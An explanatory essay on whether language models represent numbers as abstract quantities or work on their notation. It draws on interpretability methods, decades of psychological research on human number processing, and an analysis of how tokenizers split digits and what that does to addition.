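# Do language models compute over quantities or over notation?

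## What is the difference between a quantity and its notation?

People write the same quantity in different notations, such as 580, 5.8 × 10², "five hundred and eighty" and the Devanagari ५८०. A reader who knows the conventions moves between them easily. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn only from text and receive only text. Such a model might turn the different expressions into one internal quantity and calculate with that, or it might work directly on the digits and words it receives. Psychologists have debated the same question about the human mind since the 1980s.

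Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, illustrate the problem by asking which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580. One way to answer is to work out each number's magnitude, meaning how large it is regardless of how it is written, and then compare the magnitudes. Once the magnitudes are known, the notation no longer matters, so 5.7 × 10² could just as well have been written "five hundred and seventy".

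The other way is to follow rules for the symbols. An exponent of 2 moves the decimal point two places to the right, so 5.7 × 10² becomes 570. Both numerals now have three digits and the same first digit, and 8 is greater than 7 in the second place, so 580 is larger. This procedure always works, and it requires no sense of how much five hundred is. A cruder rule can also give the right answer here. A system that ignored the exponent and compared 5.7 with 580 would choose 580 and be correct by luck, but it would also choose 580 over 5.9 × 10², which is wrong. One correct answer is therefore almost no evidence of the method used. Errors are more informative, and language models make them on mixed pairs like this one, even when they compare numerals in a single notation perfectly.

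### Numbers, numerals, notations and formats

*The cognitive basis of arithmetic* (De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm, 2010) defines numbers as the abstract entities that expressions such as "seventeen" and "42" denote. A numeral is the expression. The number twelve can be written as 12, as XII or, in binary, as 1100. The same marks can also denote different numbers. For example, 11 means eleven in decimal, three in binary and two in tally marks, while 1.234 is a little over one to an English reader and more than a thousand to a German one. Readers therefore need to know which system the marks belong to before they can tell what quantity is meant.

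A notation is a system for writing numbers, which is easy to forget when the system is familiar. *Numerical Notation* (Chrisomalis, 2010), a history of about a hundred such systems, describes the common mistake of treating 62 as the number itself and every other way of writing it as a deviation. The book restricts "numerical notation" to systems that do not depend on the sounds of a language, which excludes words like "nine". Psychologists usually count number words as a notation too. This wider sense suits language models better, since digits and words both reach the model as text. It includes digits, words, scientific notation, other scripts and other conventions for separators.

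Notation differs from problem format, which is the form of the text around the numerals. "580 + 20 =" is an equation, "a shop has 580 apples and buys 20 more" is a word problem, and "print(580 + 20)" is a line of code, but all three use the same notation. Replacing 580 with "five hundred and eighty" in the equation changes the notation but not the format. An experimenter who changes both at once cannot tell which caused a drop in accuracy.

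Digits do not always express a quantity. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, give the example of 911, which may be a count or a string to dial. How close two numbers are depends on the reading. As strings, 331 and 231 are close because they differ by one digit. As quantities they are 100 apart, and 357 is much closer to 331 although two of its three digits differ. A system that works with magnitudes should therefore treat 357 as the better substitute for 331, which researchers can test.

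### Three possible designs

A system could handle several notations by way of an abstract code: one internal representation of a number, the same whatever the notation, on which all comparison and calculation runs. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose something close to this for language models, and for many kinds of input besides numbers. In their account the early stages of the model map an input into a shared space, the middle stages compute there, and the last stages turn the result back into text. If so, "5+3" and "five plus three" should land near each other. Similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Wu and colleagues state the prediction in relative terms. With M(x) for the internal representation of x, the requirement is

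sim(M("5+3"), M("five plus three")) > sim(M("5+3"), M(an unrelated sum in words)).

Under an abstract code, 580, "five hundred and eighty" and 5.8 × 10² start out different and become interchangeable once the system has read them. Accuracy can still differ between notations, because the words take more reading than the digits and an early misreading will carry through to the later steps. But the notation should not affect the calculation itself. If comparing 580 with 570 is harder than comparing 580 with 200, it should be harder by the same amount when both numbers appear as words. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh (2009), in *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*, call this additivity, meaning that the difficulty of the notation and the difficulty of the comparison add up without altering each other.

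In the opposite design, the system processes each notation separately. It might have learned that 580 exceeds 570 and that "five hundred and eighty" exceeds "five hundred and seventy" without connecting the two facts internally. Practice with digits would then do little to improve comparisons in words, and pairs that are hard to compare in one notation could be easy in another. Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580 would require an extra step to relate the two notations, and that step could fail.

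A model might also use a common code for some tasks and encoding-dependent processing for others, meaning that the notation of the input changes how the model does the task. For example, it might use a common magnitude for rough comparison but digits for exact multiplication. It would then process 5.8 × 10² just like 580 when the task is to pick the larger of two numbers, but quite differently when the task is to multiply by 37. Such mixtures are plausible, but almost any set of results will fit one of them after the fact, so the hypothesis can be tested only if its proponent names in advance the tasks that share a code.

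Psychologists have defended versions of all three designs for people without reaching a consensus. Some reject the choice itself. In a reply to Cohen Kadosh and Walsh, Piazza and Izard (2009) called the pair's definition of abstract representation "overly shallow" and their dichotomies of little help to research. This objection has some force for language models, because the same internal state can record both the size of a number and how it was written. A trace of notation therefore does not refute a common code. A common code also need not represent magnitude. A system that rewrote every numeral in decimal digits would treat 580 and 5.8 × 10² alike but would still be working on notation. Researchers can detect such a system by testing it on neighbours such as 999 and 1000, which are almost equal in size but share no digits.

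### How researchers look inside a model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. The split depends on the model. In the models Marjieh and colleagues tested, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so 580 is one token. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single characters, so 580 becomes 5, 8 and 0. "Five hundred and eighty" and 5.8 × 10² each take several tokens.

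The model turns each token into a long list of values and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how each layer updates it, by adding to what is already there:

new state = old state + information from other tokens + further processing of the result.

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and in these models it reaches only earlier ones. In scientific notation, the hidden state at the token for 5.7 is therefore the same whether the text goes on to 10² or to 10⁹. The magnitude of the whole numeral can be present only from the exponent onwards, so researchers usually examine the state at a numeral's last token. After the final layer, the model converts the last state into a probability for every possible next token.

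A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. A linear probe for magnitude multiplies each value in the hidden state by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant: predicted magnitude = w · h + b, where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b the constant. Researchers fit w and b on numerals of known magnitude, then test the probe on different numerals. The target is usually the logarithm of the number, so that 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced.

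The usual score for such a probe is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean).

A probe's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always guesses the mean. If a probe predicts 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9 for three numbers whose base-10 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, the squared errors add up to 0.02 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 2, so R² is 0.99. Yet this probe has read 10 as about 12.6 and 1,000 as about 794. The logarithms of 570 and 580 differ by less than 0.01, so a probe can score very well over a wide range of numbers and still be far too coarse to tell which of 5.7 × 10² and 580 is larger.

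Probes only observe hidden states, so researchers use activation patching to find out what a hidden state does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting internal values in one run of a model with values saved from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with landmarks. The model answers "Paris" to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" to one about the Colosseum. The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing one hidden state with a copy from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", the copied state was enough to produce the change.

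The same experiment works for numbers. A researcher asks the model which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580, and in a separate run asks the same about 5.9 × 10² and 580. The researcher then copies the model's state at the end of 5.9 × 10² into the run on 5.7 × 10². If the model now picks the first number instead of the second, the copied state carried information that the answer depends on.

### Containing, sharing and using a magnitude

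Researchers can use these tools to test three claims that are easy to confuse: that a model's hidden states contain a number's magnitude, that different notations for that number share one representation of its magnitude, and that the model calculates with that representation.

A successful probe is evidence that a model's hidden states contain a quantity, but not that different notations share a code for it, even if one probe works on both. For example, a model's hidden states might have just two values. For numerals in digits, the model stores the magnitude in the first value and leaves the second at zero; for scientific notation, it does the reverse. A probe that adds the two values recovers the magnitude perfectly from both notations, although the two codes have nothing in common. A probe trained on digits alone would put all its weight on the first value and output zero for every number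 in scientific notation. Evidence of sharing therefore has to come from cross-notation transfer, where a probe or an intervention built on one notation also works on another.

Whether a model uses a quantity is a separate question from whether it represents it. Yuchi and colleagues say their own probes reveal "representation, not usage", and experiments on other tasks have found gaps between the two. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the network that correspond to the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features in a language model that aligned best with a probe for true and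 false statements were not, in general, the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Features chosen by both alignment and how strongly they were active changed the behaviour nearly three times as often.

A model may represent several forms of input in a common way but make little use of that representation when it answers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied relations between words, such as opposites, in three forms: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. It ranked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far patching a head pushed the model towards the right answer, and separately by how consistently the head's output tracked the relation across the three forms. In each of the four models, the top tens of the two rankings had at most one head in common. Adding the output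 of the most consistent heads to a new run still moved the model towards the right relation, less strongly than the output of the heads that ranked highest for patching but more evenly across forms. The experiment did not involve numbers, so it cannot settle what happens with 580, but it does make it unsafe to infer that a model uses a common representation to answer just because it has one.

For numbers, the most direct test combines patching with a change of notation. The experimenter copies the hidden state from the end of "five hundred and ninety" into a run where the model must pick the larger of 5.7 × 10² and 580. If the model then picks the first number, and copying "five hundred and sixty" instead does not change its answer, the two notations share a representation of magnitude and the comparison depends on it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may hold the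 same information at another token or in another layer.

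## Do people convert numbers into one abstract code?

Psychologists have had to infer how people represent numbers from response times, recordings of brain activity and the errors of brain-damaged patients. They cannot copy an internal state from one human thought into another, as researchers can with language models. Three theories have framed the psychological research since the 1980s and early 1990s. They differ mainly in how long a numeral's notation continues to matter after a person reads it.

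### The three theories

McCloskey, Caramazza and Basili (1985), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Number Processing and Calculation*, proposed a modular model, with separate components for reading numerals, calculating and producing answers. McCloskey (1992), in *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*, described the abstract code through which the components communicate. It lists the basic quantities in a number and the power of ten that goes with each. Both 5030 and "five thousand thirty" become

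{5}10EXP3, {3}10EXP1,

which means five thousands and three tens. The braces mark quantities, not digits. To multiply 64 by 59 on paper, a person reads the 4 and the 9, converts both into the code, retrieves {3}10EXP1, {6}10EXP0 from a memory for multiplication facts, then converts the {6} back into a digit and writes it down. The memory for facts never receives a digit or a word. Reading 3020 aloud follows the same route, from digits to meaning to words. McCloskey's code is abstract, but it is not a simple measure of size. It keeps the tens structure of decimal notation, so neighbours such as 999 and 1000 have quite different codes.

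In Dehaene's triple-code model (1992), people use a visual code to recognise digits, a verbal code for number words and remembered arithmetic facts, and an analogue code for magnitude. Dehaene (2002) describes the analogue code as something like a number line, on which each number activates a spread of positions and the overlap between two spreads indicates how similar the quantities are. The task determines which code a person uses. Someone comparing 7 with "nine" converts both into the analogue code, while someone recalling 7 × 8 converts the digits into words. Notation therefore affects how a person reads the numeral but not the comparison or recall that follows. The model is a version of the mixed design, and it specifies in advance which tasks use which code.

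The triple-code model also lets people turn digits into words directly, without going through magnitude. McCloskey saw no need for this direct route. The digit 2 may become "two", "twelve" or "twenty" depending on its position, so direct translation would need rules about as complex as those for the route through meaning. A later review, *Numbers and Language* (2018), nevertheless lists the direct route among the field's findings, and the nature of the "number quantity system" among its open questions.

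Campbell and Clark (1988), in *An Encoding-Complex View of Cognitive Number Processing*, proposed a model with no central abstract code. In the strong form of their view, people have only specific codes, such as the look of a digit, the sound of a number word, the movements of saying it and an analogue sense of size. Associations link these codes, so any of them can activate the others, and any can take part in reading, calculating or answering. In their view, the digit 7 and the word "seven" activate different mixtures of codes, so notation can influence retrieval and calculation as well as reading. The mixture also depends on a person's experience with numbers. For example, most Japanese people learn their multiplication tables as spoken rhymes and may rely more on sound than people who learned them from a page.

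McCloskey complained that Campbell and Clark had not said which codes people use for which tasks, or how they use them. This is a fair criticism of the strong form of their view, because a network in which anything can activate anything else will fit nearly any result, while experiments could refute McCloskey's own model much more easily.

### Evidence from brain damage

Brain damage sometimes destroys one numerical skill and spares another. In a case from 1969, a man who had probably had a stroke was given 4 + 5. He said "eight" and wrote 5, but chose 9 from a list of possible answers, so he could evidently read the problem and do the sum. Another patient wrote "two hundred forty-two" as 20042, but could always tell which of two spoken numbers was larger. McCloskey took such cases as evidence that people read, calculate and produce numerals by separate processes. Those processes could still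 pass numbers to each other as digits, so the cases alone are not evidence of a common code.

The case of PS, a 40-year-old financial planner who had had a stroke, is a more direct test. PS could read and write numerals but often failed to recall the products of single digits. McCloskey and colleagues presented multiplication problems as digits, as written words and as dots on strips of paper, and for each, asked for answers in all three forms. On problems without zeros, PS got 12% wrong with digits, 13% with words and 13% with dots. The form of the answer made equally little difference. PS also tended to fail on the same problems across forms, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 between them.

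This is strong evidence that PS used one memory for multiplication facts in all three forms. But PS may have turned every problem into words rather than abstract quantities, as the triple-code model would suggest, and McCloskey acknowledged this possibility. McCloskey tentatively argued for quantities because PS's wrong answers were usually the answers to numerically close problems. An example would be answering 7 × 8 with 48, which is the answer to 6 × 8. In 172 of 182 errors of this kind, the substituted factor was within two of the correct one. But children also recite neighbouring rows of the multiplication table one after the other, so a verbal memory could produce the same errors.

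McCloskey and colleagues also studied RH, who had lost several number skills after surgery for a brain tumour. RH translated numbers between digits, spoken words, written words and dots, in all twelve possible directions. If people read a numeral into a common code and then produce the answer from that code, two independent kinds of error should combine as

P(error) = r + p − rp,

where r is the chance of misreading the numeral and p the chance of producing the wrong answer. For reading digits aloud, the researchers estimated r at 0.031 and p at 0.224. The formula then gives 24.8% errors, and RH made 25.5%. Eight such estimates, four for reading and four for producing, reproduced all twelve error rates closely. This was not a trivial success. When the researchers shuffled the observed rates at random among the tasks, the model failed to fit in 498 of 500 shuffles. RH's reading and producing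 of numerals therefore seem to have met at a common point, although that point could again have been a notation.

Campbell and Clark drew the opposite conclusion from HY, another of McCloskey's patients. HY read nearly 5,000 numerals aloud and got 14% wrong, mostly by saying a word of the same kind as the right one, such as "fourteen" for "seventeen". He did well on tasks that only required understanding digits, so McCloskey attributed the errors to a problem retrieving spoken words. On McCloskey's theory, the look of a digit should no longer matter by that stage. Campbell and Clark asked eight people to rate how alike each pair of digits looked. They found that HY confused two words more often when the digits looked alike, when the numbers were close, and when both were odd or both even. Together these factors accounted for 49% of the variation in HY's errors among the words from one to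 nine, and for about a third among the teens and the tens. Visual similarity contributed 23 of the 49 percentage points, but only 8 points among the tens.

A modular theory could explain the effect of visual similarity by adding direct links between reading and speech, as Campbell and Clark noted, but notation would then affect processing beyond the reading stage. Their second argument was that HY could match number words to digits and compare digits perfectly, yet had trouble comparing number words. McCloskey showed that this argument rested on a mistake about dates. HY failed the comparison in September 1983 and passed the matching test in 1984, after his reading of number words had improved. In that later period, he compared number words correctly 40 times out of 42. The correction refutes the second argument, but the effect of visual similarity remains.

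### The distance effect

When people judge which of two numbers is larger, they are slower and make more errors the closer the numbers are. Moyer and Landauer reported this distance effect for digits in 1967, and other researchers have since found it for number words, dot patterns and Japanese numerals. At a given distance, larger numbers are also harder to compare, so 8 against 9 takes longer than 2 against 3. The same holds for weights and other physical quantities, where the difficulty depends on the ratio between the two quantities, so many psychologists have taken the distance effect as a sign that people compare magnitudes.

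Studies disagree on whether the distance effect is the same in every notation. Feder, Graithzer and Pinhas (2024), in *Symbolic representations of infinity*, cite one study in which people compared number words more slowly than digits but showed similar distance effects in both, as a shared magnitude code predicts. They also cite experiments by Cohen Kadosh and colleagues that found a smaller effect for words. According to Anceresi, Zdanowski and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations*, one such difference appeared when each new trial began only 200 milliseconds after the last response.

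Even perfectly equal distance effects would not prove that digits and words share a code. Suppose each number n produces an internal signal that varies around ln n with a standard deviation σ, and a person chooses the number with the larger signal. The chance of choosing wrongly between a and b is

P(error) = Φ(−|ln a − ln b| / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ = 0.1, the person would be wrong about 20% of the time on 8 and 9, about 4% of the time on 7 and 9, and almost never on 2 and 9. Nothing in the formula depends on whether digits and words produce their signals in the same system. Two separate systems with the same σ would give identical distance effects. They might well have a similar σ, since people learn the same number sequence in both notations. Unequal effects are not decisive either, because the reading of words could add noise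 to a signal that both notations share.

The distance effect need not come from magnitude. In an experiment that Anceresi and colleagues describe, participants learned new symbols for the numbers 1 to 3 and 7 to 9, but none for 4 to 6. They then compared the symbols for 3 and 7 as quickly and accurately as symbols for consecutive numbers. The difficulty depended on the order of the symbols, in which 3 and 7 were neighbors, rather than on the difference of four between the numbers. A distance effect in a language model need not come from magnitude either.

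### Does notation slow the calculation or only the reading?

People usually solve 8 + 6 faster than "eight + six". All three theories can explain this, because words take longer to read. The disputed finding is that words slow people down more on large problems than on small ones. Suppose someone takes 0.8 seconds for 2 + 3, 1.0 seconds for 8 + 6 and 1.1 seconds for "two + three". If words only add a fixed 0.3 seconds of reading time, "eight + six" should take 1.3 seconds. If it takes 1.5 seconds, either the person calculates more slowly with words, or the words in the large problem take especially long to read.

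McCloskey defended the reading explanation against earlier evidence of the same sort. In the 1980s, Gonzalez and Kolers asked people to judge sums such as 3 + IV = VII and found that response times rose with the number of Roman numerals. They concluded that people calculate with the notation itself. McCloskey replied that people may simply need longer to read each Roman numeral. In two other studies, bilingual people added up to four numbers and answered more slowly in their less preferred language, but each extra addition took the same time in both, so the language evidently did not affect the individual steps. McCloskey conceded that the participants may have used an abstract code or may have translated everything into their preferred language and calculated there.

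Campbell and Fugelsang (2001) looked for an effect that reading could not explain. Participants judged whether addition equations were true or false. Words again slowed people more than digits did, especially on large problems, but this extra slowing on large problems was greater for true equations than for false ones. "Eight + six = fourteen" and "eight + six = fifteen" have the same numbers on the left, so slow reading does not easily explain the difference. Myers and Szücs (2015), in *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific*, describe a related finding from a study by Campbell and two colleagues. Odd numbers made addition harder, and more so in words than in digits, but this pattern did not appear in multiplication. If odd number words were just slow to read, they should have slowed multiplication too.

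Participants' reports suggest a reason. In experiments that Myers and Szücs review, people said after each sum how they had solved it. They reported remembering the answer more often with digits and working it out more often with words. Notation therefore affects the method people use, but this doesn't show that they hold the numbers in different codes. Someone could convert both notations into one code and still fall back on counting when the problem looks unfamiliar. Metcalfe (2010), in a doctoral thesis, tested the role of familiarity by giving people practice on sums such as "three + four" and "six + nine". They then reported remembering the answer more often for new combinations of the practised words, such as "four + six".

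Myers and Szücs tried to remove the effect of reading from the comparison. They showed participants one number briefly, removed it, and then showed a second number along with a proposed sum. If people store the first number in an abstract code, its original notation should not matter by the time they add. Yet participants' response times depended on that notation when the second number was a digit. This is good evidence that people remember something about the notation, unless they were still converting the first number when the second appeared. An earlier experiment of the same kind gave a less clear result. It found a difference between written and spoken words, but digits fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

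### The search for a common code in the parietal cortex

Dehaene's theory places the analogue magnitude code in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal cortex, towards the upper back of the brain. Brain scans show activity there when people compare numbers or calculate, whether they see digits, words or dots. The timing of brain activity also seemed to fit a shared code. Dehaene recorded electrical activity from people's scalps (electroencephalography, or EEG) while they judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Numbers close to 5 produced a stronger signal than distant ones, starting about 175 milliseconds after a digit appeared and about 190 milliseconds after a word. One reading is that people make the same comparison in both cases but start it slightly later for words.

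Temple and Posner found that the EEG distance effect ran in opposite directions for dots and digits. Libertus, Woldorff and Brannon (2007), in *Electrophysiological evidence for notation independence in numerical processing*, reproduced this reversal with twelve participants. They attributed it to the large visual difference between displays of one dot and nine dots, which affects the brain's early visual responses. When they used only displays of 8 to 30 dots, the effect ran in the same direction as for digits.

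Similar signals can still come from different cells, so researchers have used repetition to test whether two notations activate the same ones. Brain cells usually respond less to something they have just responded to. If seeing "five" weakens the later response to 5, the two notations probably activate some of the same cells. Rączy, Czarnecka and colleagues (2020), in *Tactile to visual number priming in the left intraparietal cortex*, tested 23 sighted women who had learned to read Braille. The women felt a Braille numeral, then saw a digit and pressed the button for that digit. When the two numbers were the same, activity in parts of the intraparietal sulcus was lower and responses were faster, at 1,081 milliseconds against 1,117. When a number word came before the digit, repetition sped up responses more but had only a weak effect on brain activity. The Braille result may have another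 explanation, because feeling a 5 may have prepared the women to press the button for 5. Other repetition studies conflict. Piazza and colleagues (2007) found an effect across dots and symbols, but Cohen Kadosh and colleagues (2011) found none across notations.

Studies that use decoders, the counterpart of probes in language models, seem less favorable to a common code. *Automatic integration of numerical formats examined with frequency-tagged EEG* (Marinova, Georges and colleagues, 2021) reviews work by Bulthé and colleagues, who trained classifiers to distinguish numbers using activity in the intraparietal sulcus. The classifiers reached about 77% accuracy on dots but stayed below 57% both on digits and when transferring between digits and dots. The failure to transfer is weak evidence against a shared code, because the classifiers could barely distinguish the digits even without transfer.

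Marinova and colleagues' own experiment has a similar weakness. They showed 19 students ten numbers a second. Most of the numbers were below 5, but every eighth was above 5, so a brain that registers magnitude should respond 1.25 times a second. The response appeared when the stream mixed digits with words or words with dots, but not reliably when it mixed digits with dots. Digits and dots could lack a shared code, but digits on their own gave a significant response in only one of three scalp regions, so the weak result may instead reflect a weak signal from the digits.

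### Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's challenge

In 2009, Cohen Kadosh and Walsh turned such doubts into a general case against the abstract code in *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*. They pointed out that most of the evidence for it consists of null results, in which researchers looked for a difference between notations and did not find one. An experiment can miss a real difference because it has too few participants or too crude a task. Activity in the same area also does not imply the same representation, because one measurement in a brain scan covers a great many cells, and cells for digits could lie among cells for words. Myers and Szücs add that the shared activity may belong to a comparison process that works on several different representations.

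*Multi-Representation of Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Numerical Magnitude in Chinese Number Processing* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2011) shows that whether notation affects number judgements can depend on where the numerals appear. The Chinese numerals for one, two and three consist of one, two and three strokes, so they show the quantity as well as name it. Nineteen students judged whether Chinese and Arabic numerals were above or below 5. When the numerals appeared at the centre of gaze, notation made no significant difference. When they appeared slightly to one side, the students were faster and more accurate with the small Chinese numerals than with the small Arabic ones. An experiment that used only central numerals would have counted as support for a common code.

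Among the replies published with Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's article, *Numerical representations are neither abstract nor automatic* (2009) supported them and went further, arguing that researchers had been wrong to conclude that people automatically grasp the meaning of a numeral they see. *Abstract or not abstract?* (2009) objected that abstractness is a matter of degree, and suggested that people may use one kind of code automatically and another when they attend to the number. *Are non-abstract brain representations of number developmentally plausible?* (2009) asked how children would come to build a separate magnitude code for each notation, which the theory did not specify. In their response, *Non-abstract numerical representations in the IPS* (2009), Cohen Kadosh and Walsh maintained that people's default representations are not abstract. This claim about defaults leaves room for people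 to form a common representation when a task requires one.

The null-result objection is sound, but it only weakens the case for an abstract code. The positive evidence for separate codes is also inconclusive, because differences between notations can arise in reading or in the choice of method. No experiment on either side has ruled out the other's explanation.

### How experience with a notation affects its use

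Some recent work traces notation effects to how people learn numbers. Anceresi and colleagues cite a study of Filipino–English bilinguals who solved simple additions faster and more accurately in digits or English than in Filipino. Filipino was their first language, but they had learned arithmetic in English. Practice with a notation evidently affects performance more than general fluency in the language does.

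Anceresi and colleagues then asked whether everyday text could explain such differences. They used fastText, a program that had learned from about 11 billion words of Italian to represent each word as a list of 300 values based on the contexts in which it occurs. For pairs of numbers below 20, they measured how far apart the program placed the two digits and, separately, the two number words. Both distances rose with the numerical difference, with correlations of 0.86 for digits and 0.85 for words. The researchers had never matched a digit with its word, so each set of distances resembled a distance effect without a shared magnitude code to produce it.

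In a second experiment, 55 Italian students chose the larger of two digits or two number words, taking 526 milliseconds on average with digits and 830 with words. The researchers compared how well different measures predicted these times using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where a lower score is better and a gap of more than 2 counts as evidence. For digits, the text-based distance between digits predicted response times better than the text-based distance between words, by 4.3 points, and better than the true numerical difference, by 9.2. For words, the two text-based measures did about equally well, and both did better than the numerical difference. Only the text-based distance between words predicted errors with words, while no measure was clearly best at predicting errors with digits.

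The paper calls this partial notation dependence, which seems right. However, the two text-based measures correlate strongly with each other, and the analysis covered only 21 pairs because it left out one and six, whose Italian names have other meanings. The study also cannot show that people store anything like fastText's distances. It does offer a possible explanation for notation effects that does not depend on slow reading, which is that a learner who meets digits and words in different contexts will form somewhat different associations with each. This also partly answers the question about development.

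### Four tests for any system

The dispute about humans suggests four tests for any system that handles numbers in several notations, including a language model. One is whether performance follows the same pattern in each notation. If the system uses an abstract code, the same problems should be hard and the same kinds of error should occur in every notation, as with PS, even if one notation is harder overall. Passing this test is weak evidence by itself, because separate codes with similar properties would also pass.

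The effect of notation should also be confined to reading the numeral. For response times, this is additivity, with the same extra cost for a large problem in both notations:

T(words, large) − T(words, small) = T(digits, large) − T(digits, small).

Researchers need to measure reading separately, for example by having people name the numerals without calculating. Otherwise, slow reading of number words can be mistaken for an effect on calculation. Error rates need a different comparison, because independent errors in reading and calculation combine by the formula that fitted RH rather than simply adding up.

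A test of cross-notation transfer is informative only if the decoder works well on new examples within each notation. The classifiers for digits in the parietal cortex did not meet this condition. The task must also separate the number from the response, because otherwise the decoder could succeed by detecting which button a person is about to press or which answer a model is about to give.

Causal substitution is the most demanding test for a shared code, and activation patching makes it possible in a language model. If a system calculates 7 + 5 with a shared code, replacing its state for 7 with the state that "nine" produces should change its answer from 12 to 14. Brain damage is the nearest equivalent in the human evidence, but it only disrupts a process and cannot replace one number with another.

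## How does tokenization change the arithmetic a model has to do?

A language model receives the numeral 8302080 only as tokens, which may be seven single digits, or 830, 208 and 0, or 8, 302 and 080, depending on its tokenizer. The notation is the same in each case, but the split determines which digits share a token, and so what the model has to do to add numbers.

### How tokenizers split numbers

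Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, adding each merged pair to the vocabulary. This yields useful pieces of words, but it splits numbers into whichever strings of digits happened to be frequent. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) shows that one such tokenizer, from around 2020, split 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1. The first token therefore stood for a number of thousands in 2249, hundreds in 2250, and tens in 2251, and nothing in the token itself indicated which.

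Before merging starts, developers now usually apply a rule for numbers that splits the text into chunks, and no token can cross a chunk boundary. Some rules make every digit its own chunk. Others split a run of digits into groups of three, either from the left, which puts any leftover digits at the end, or from the right, as commas do. The rule sets only the maximum number of digits in a token. *TokEval* (2026) describes tokenizers whose rule allowed groups of three but whose vocabulary had no number tokens longer than one digit.

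*Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) compares using tokens of one to three digits to doing arithmetic in base 1,000. A model that reads single digits has to learn to add 100 pairs of symbols. A model with a token for every number from 0 to 999 has to learn a million pairs, but it needs only about a third as many tokens to represent a long number.

Current models differ in which rule they use. (Spaces in the table mark the boundaries between tokens.)

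| Rule | 8302080 becomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | Qwen3, Gemini 2.5, Mistral's Tekken tokenizer |
| Threes from the left | 830 208 0 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, probably Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Threes from the right | 8 302 080 | Trinity Large |

The entries for Qwen3, Tekken, GPT-4o and Llama 3 follow *TokSuite* (2025), and the entry for Gemini 2.5 follows *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025). According to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o's rule is the default for recent OpenAI tokenizers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) fully describes the rule for Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI.

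The evidence on Claude is indirect. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) lengthened a number one digit at a time and used Anthropic's service to count the tokens at each length. The count rose at the first digit and at every third digit after that, up to the fortieth. The paper concludes that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 group digits in threes from the left. However, grouping from the right would give the same counts, so the test establishes the size of the groups but not the direction of grouping.

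### Adding 8302080 and 3529456 token by token

The correct sum is 11831536. If a tokenizer groups from the right, the three numbers break up as follows:

8302080 = 8 × 10⁶ + 302 × 10³ + 080
3529456 = 3 × 10⁶ + 529 × 10³ + 456
11831536 = 11 × 10⁶ + 831 × 10³ + 536

Each column has one place value, and each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it. In other problems, a column's sum may exceed 999, so that a 1 carries to the column on its left, but the columns stay aligned.

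If the tokenizer groups from the left, the same numbers break up differently:

8302080 = 830 × 10⁴ + 208 × 10 + 0
3529456 = 352 × 10⁴ + 945 × 10 + 6
11831536 = 118 × 10⁵ + 315 × 10² + 36

In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the answer has one more digit than the addends, so its tokens have different place values. To write the first token, 118, the model must in effect add 830 and 352 to get 1182, then add 1 because the remaining digits, 2080 and 9456, sum to more than 10,000. The result is 1183, but a token holds only three digits, so the 3 moves to the next token, 315, where it is followed by the first two digits of the remaining 1536. No token of the answer is the sum of the addends' tokens in the same position, with or without a carry.

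The misalignment depends on the length of the answer. If the first addend is 3302080 instead, the sum is 6831536, which has seven digits like the addends. The tokens 330, 208 and 0 then line up with 352, 945 and 6, and with 683, 153 and 6 in the answer. The tokenizer splits the addends the same way in both problems.

### What happened when researchers added commas

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grouped digits from the left, and Singh and Strouse tested whether this made the models worse at addition. They could send the models only text and couldn't choose the tokens directly, so they used commas to group the digits from the right. No token in the vocabulary combined digits with a comma, so writing 8,302,080 forced the groups 8, 302 and 080. The test had 90 problems with addends of seven to nine digits, and each prompt began with up to eight solved examples. With eight examples, commas raised the accuracy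 of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8%, and that of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%.

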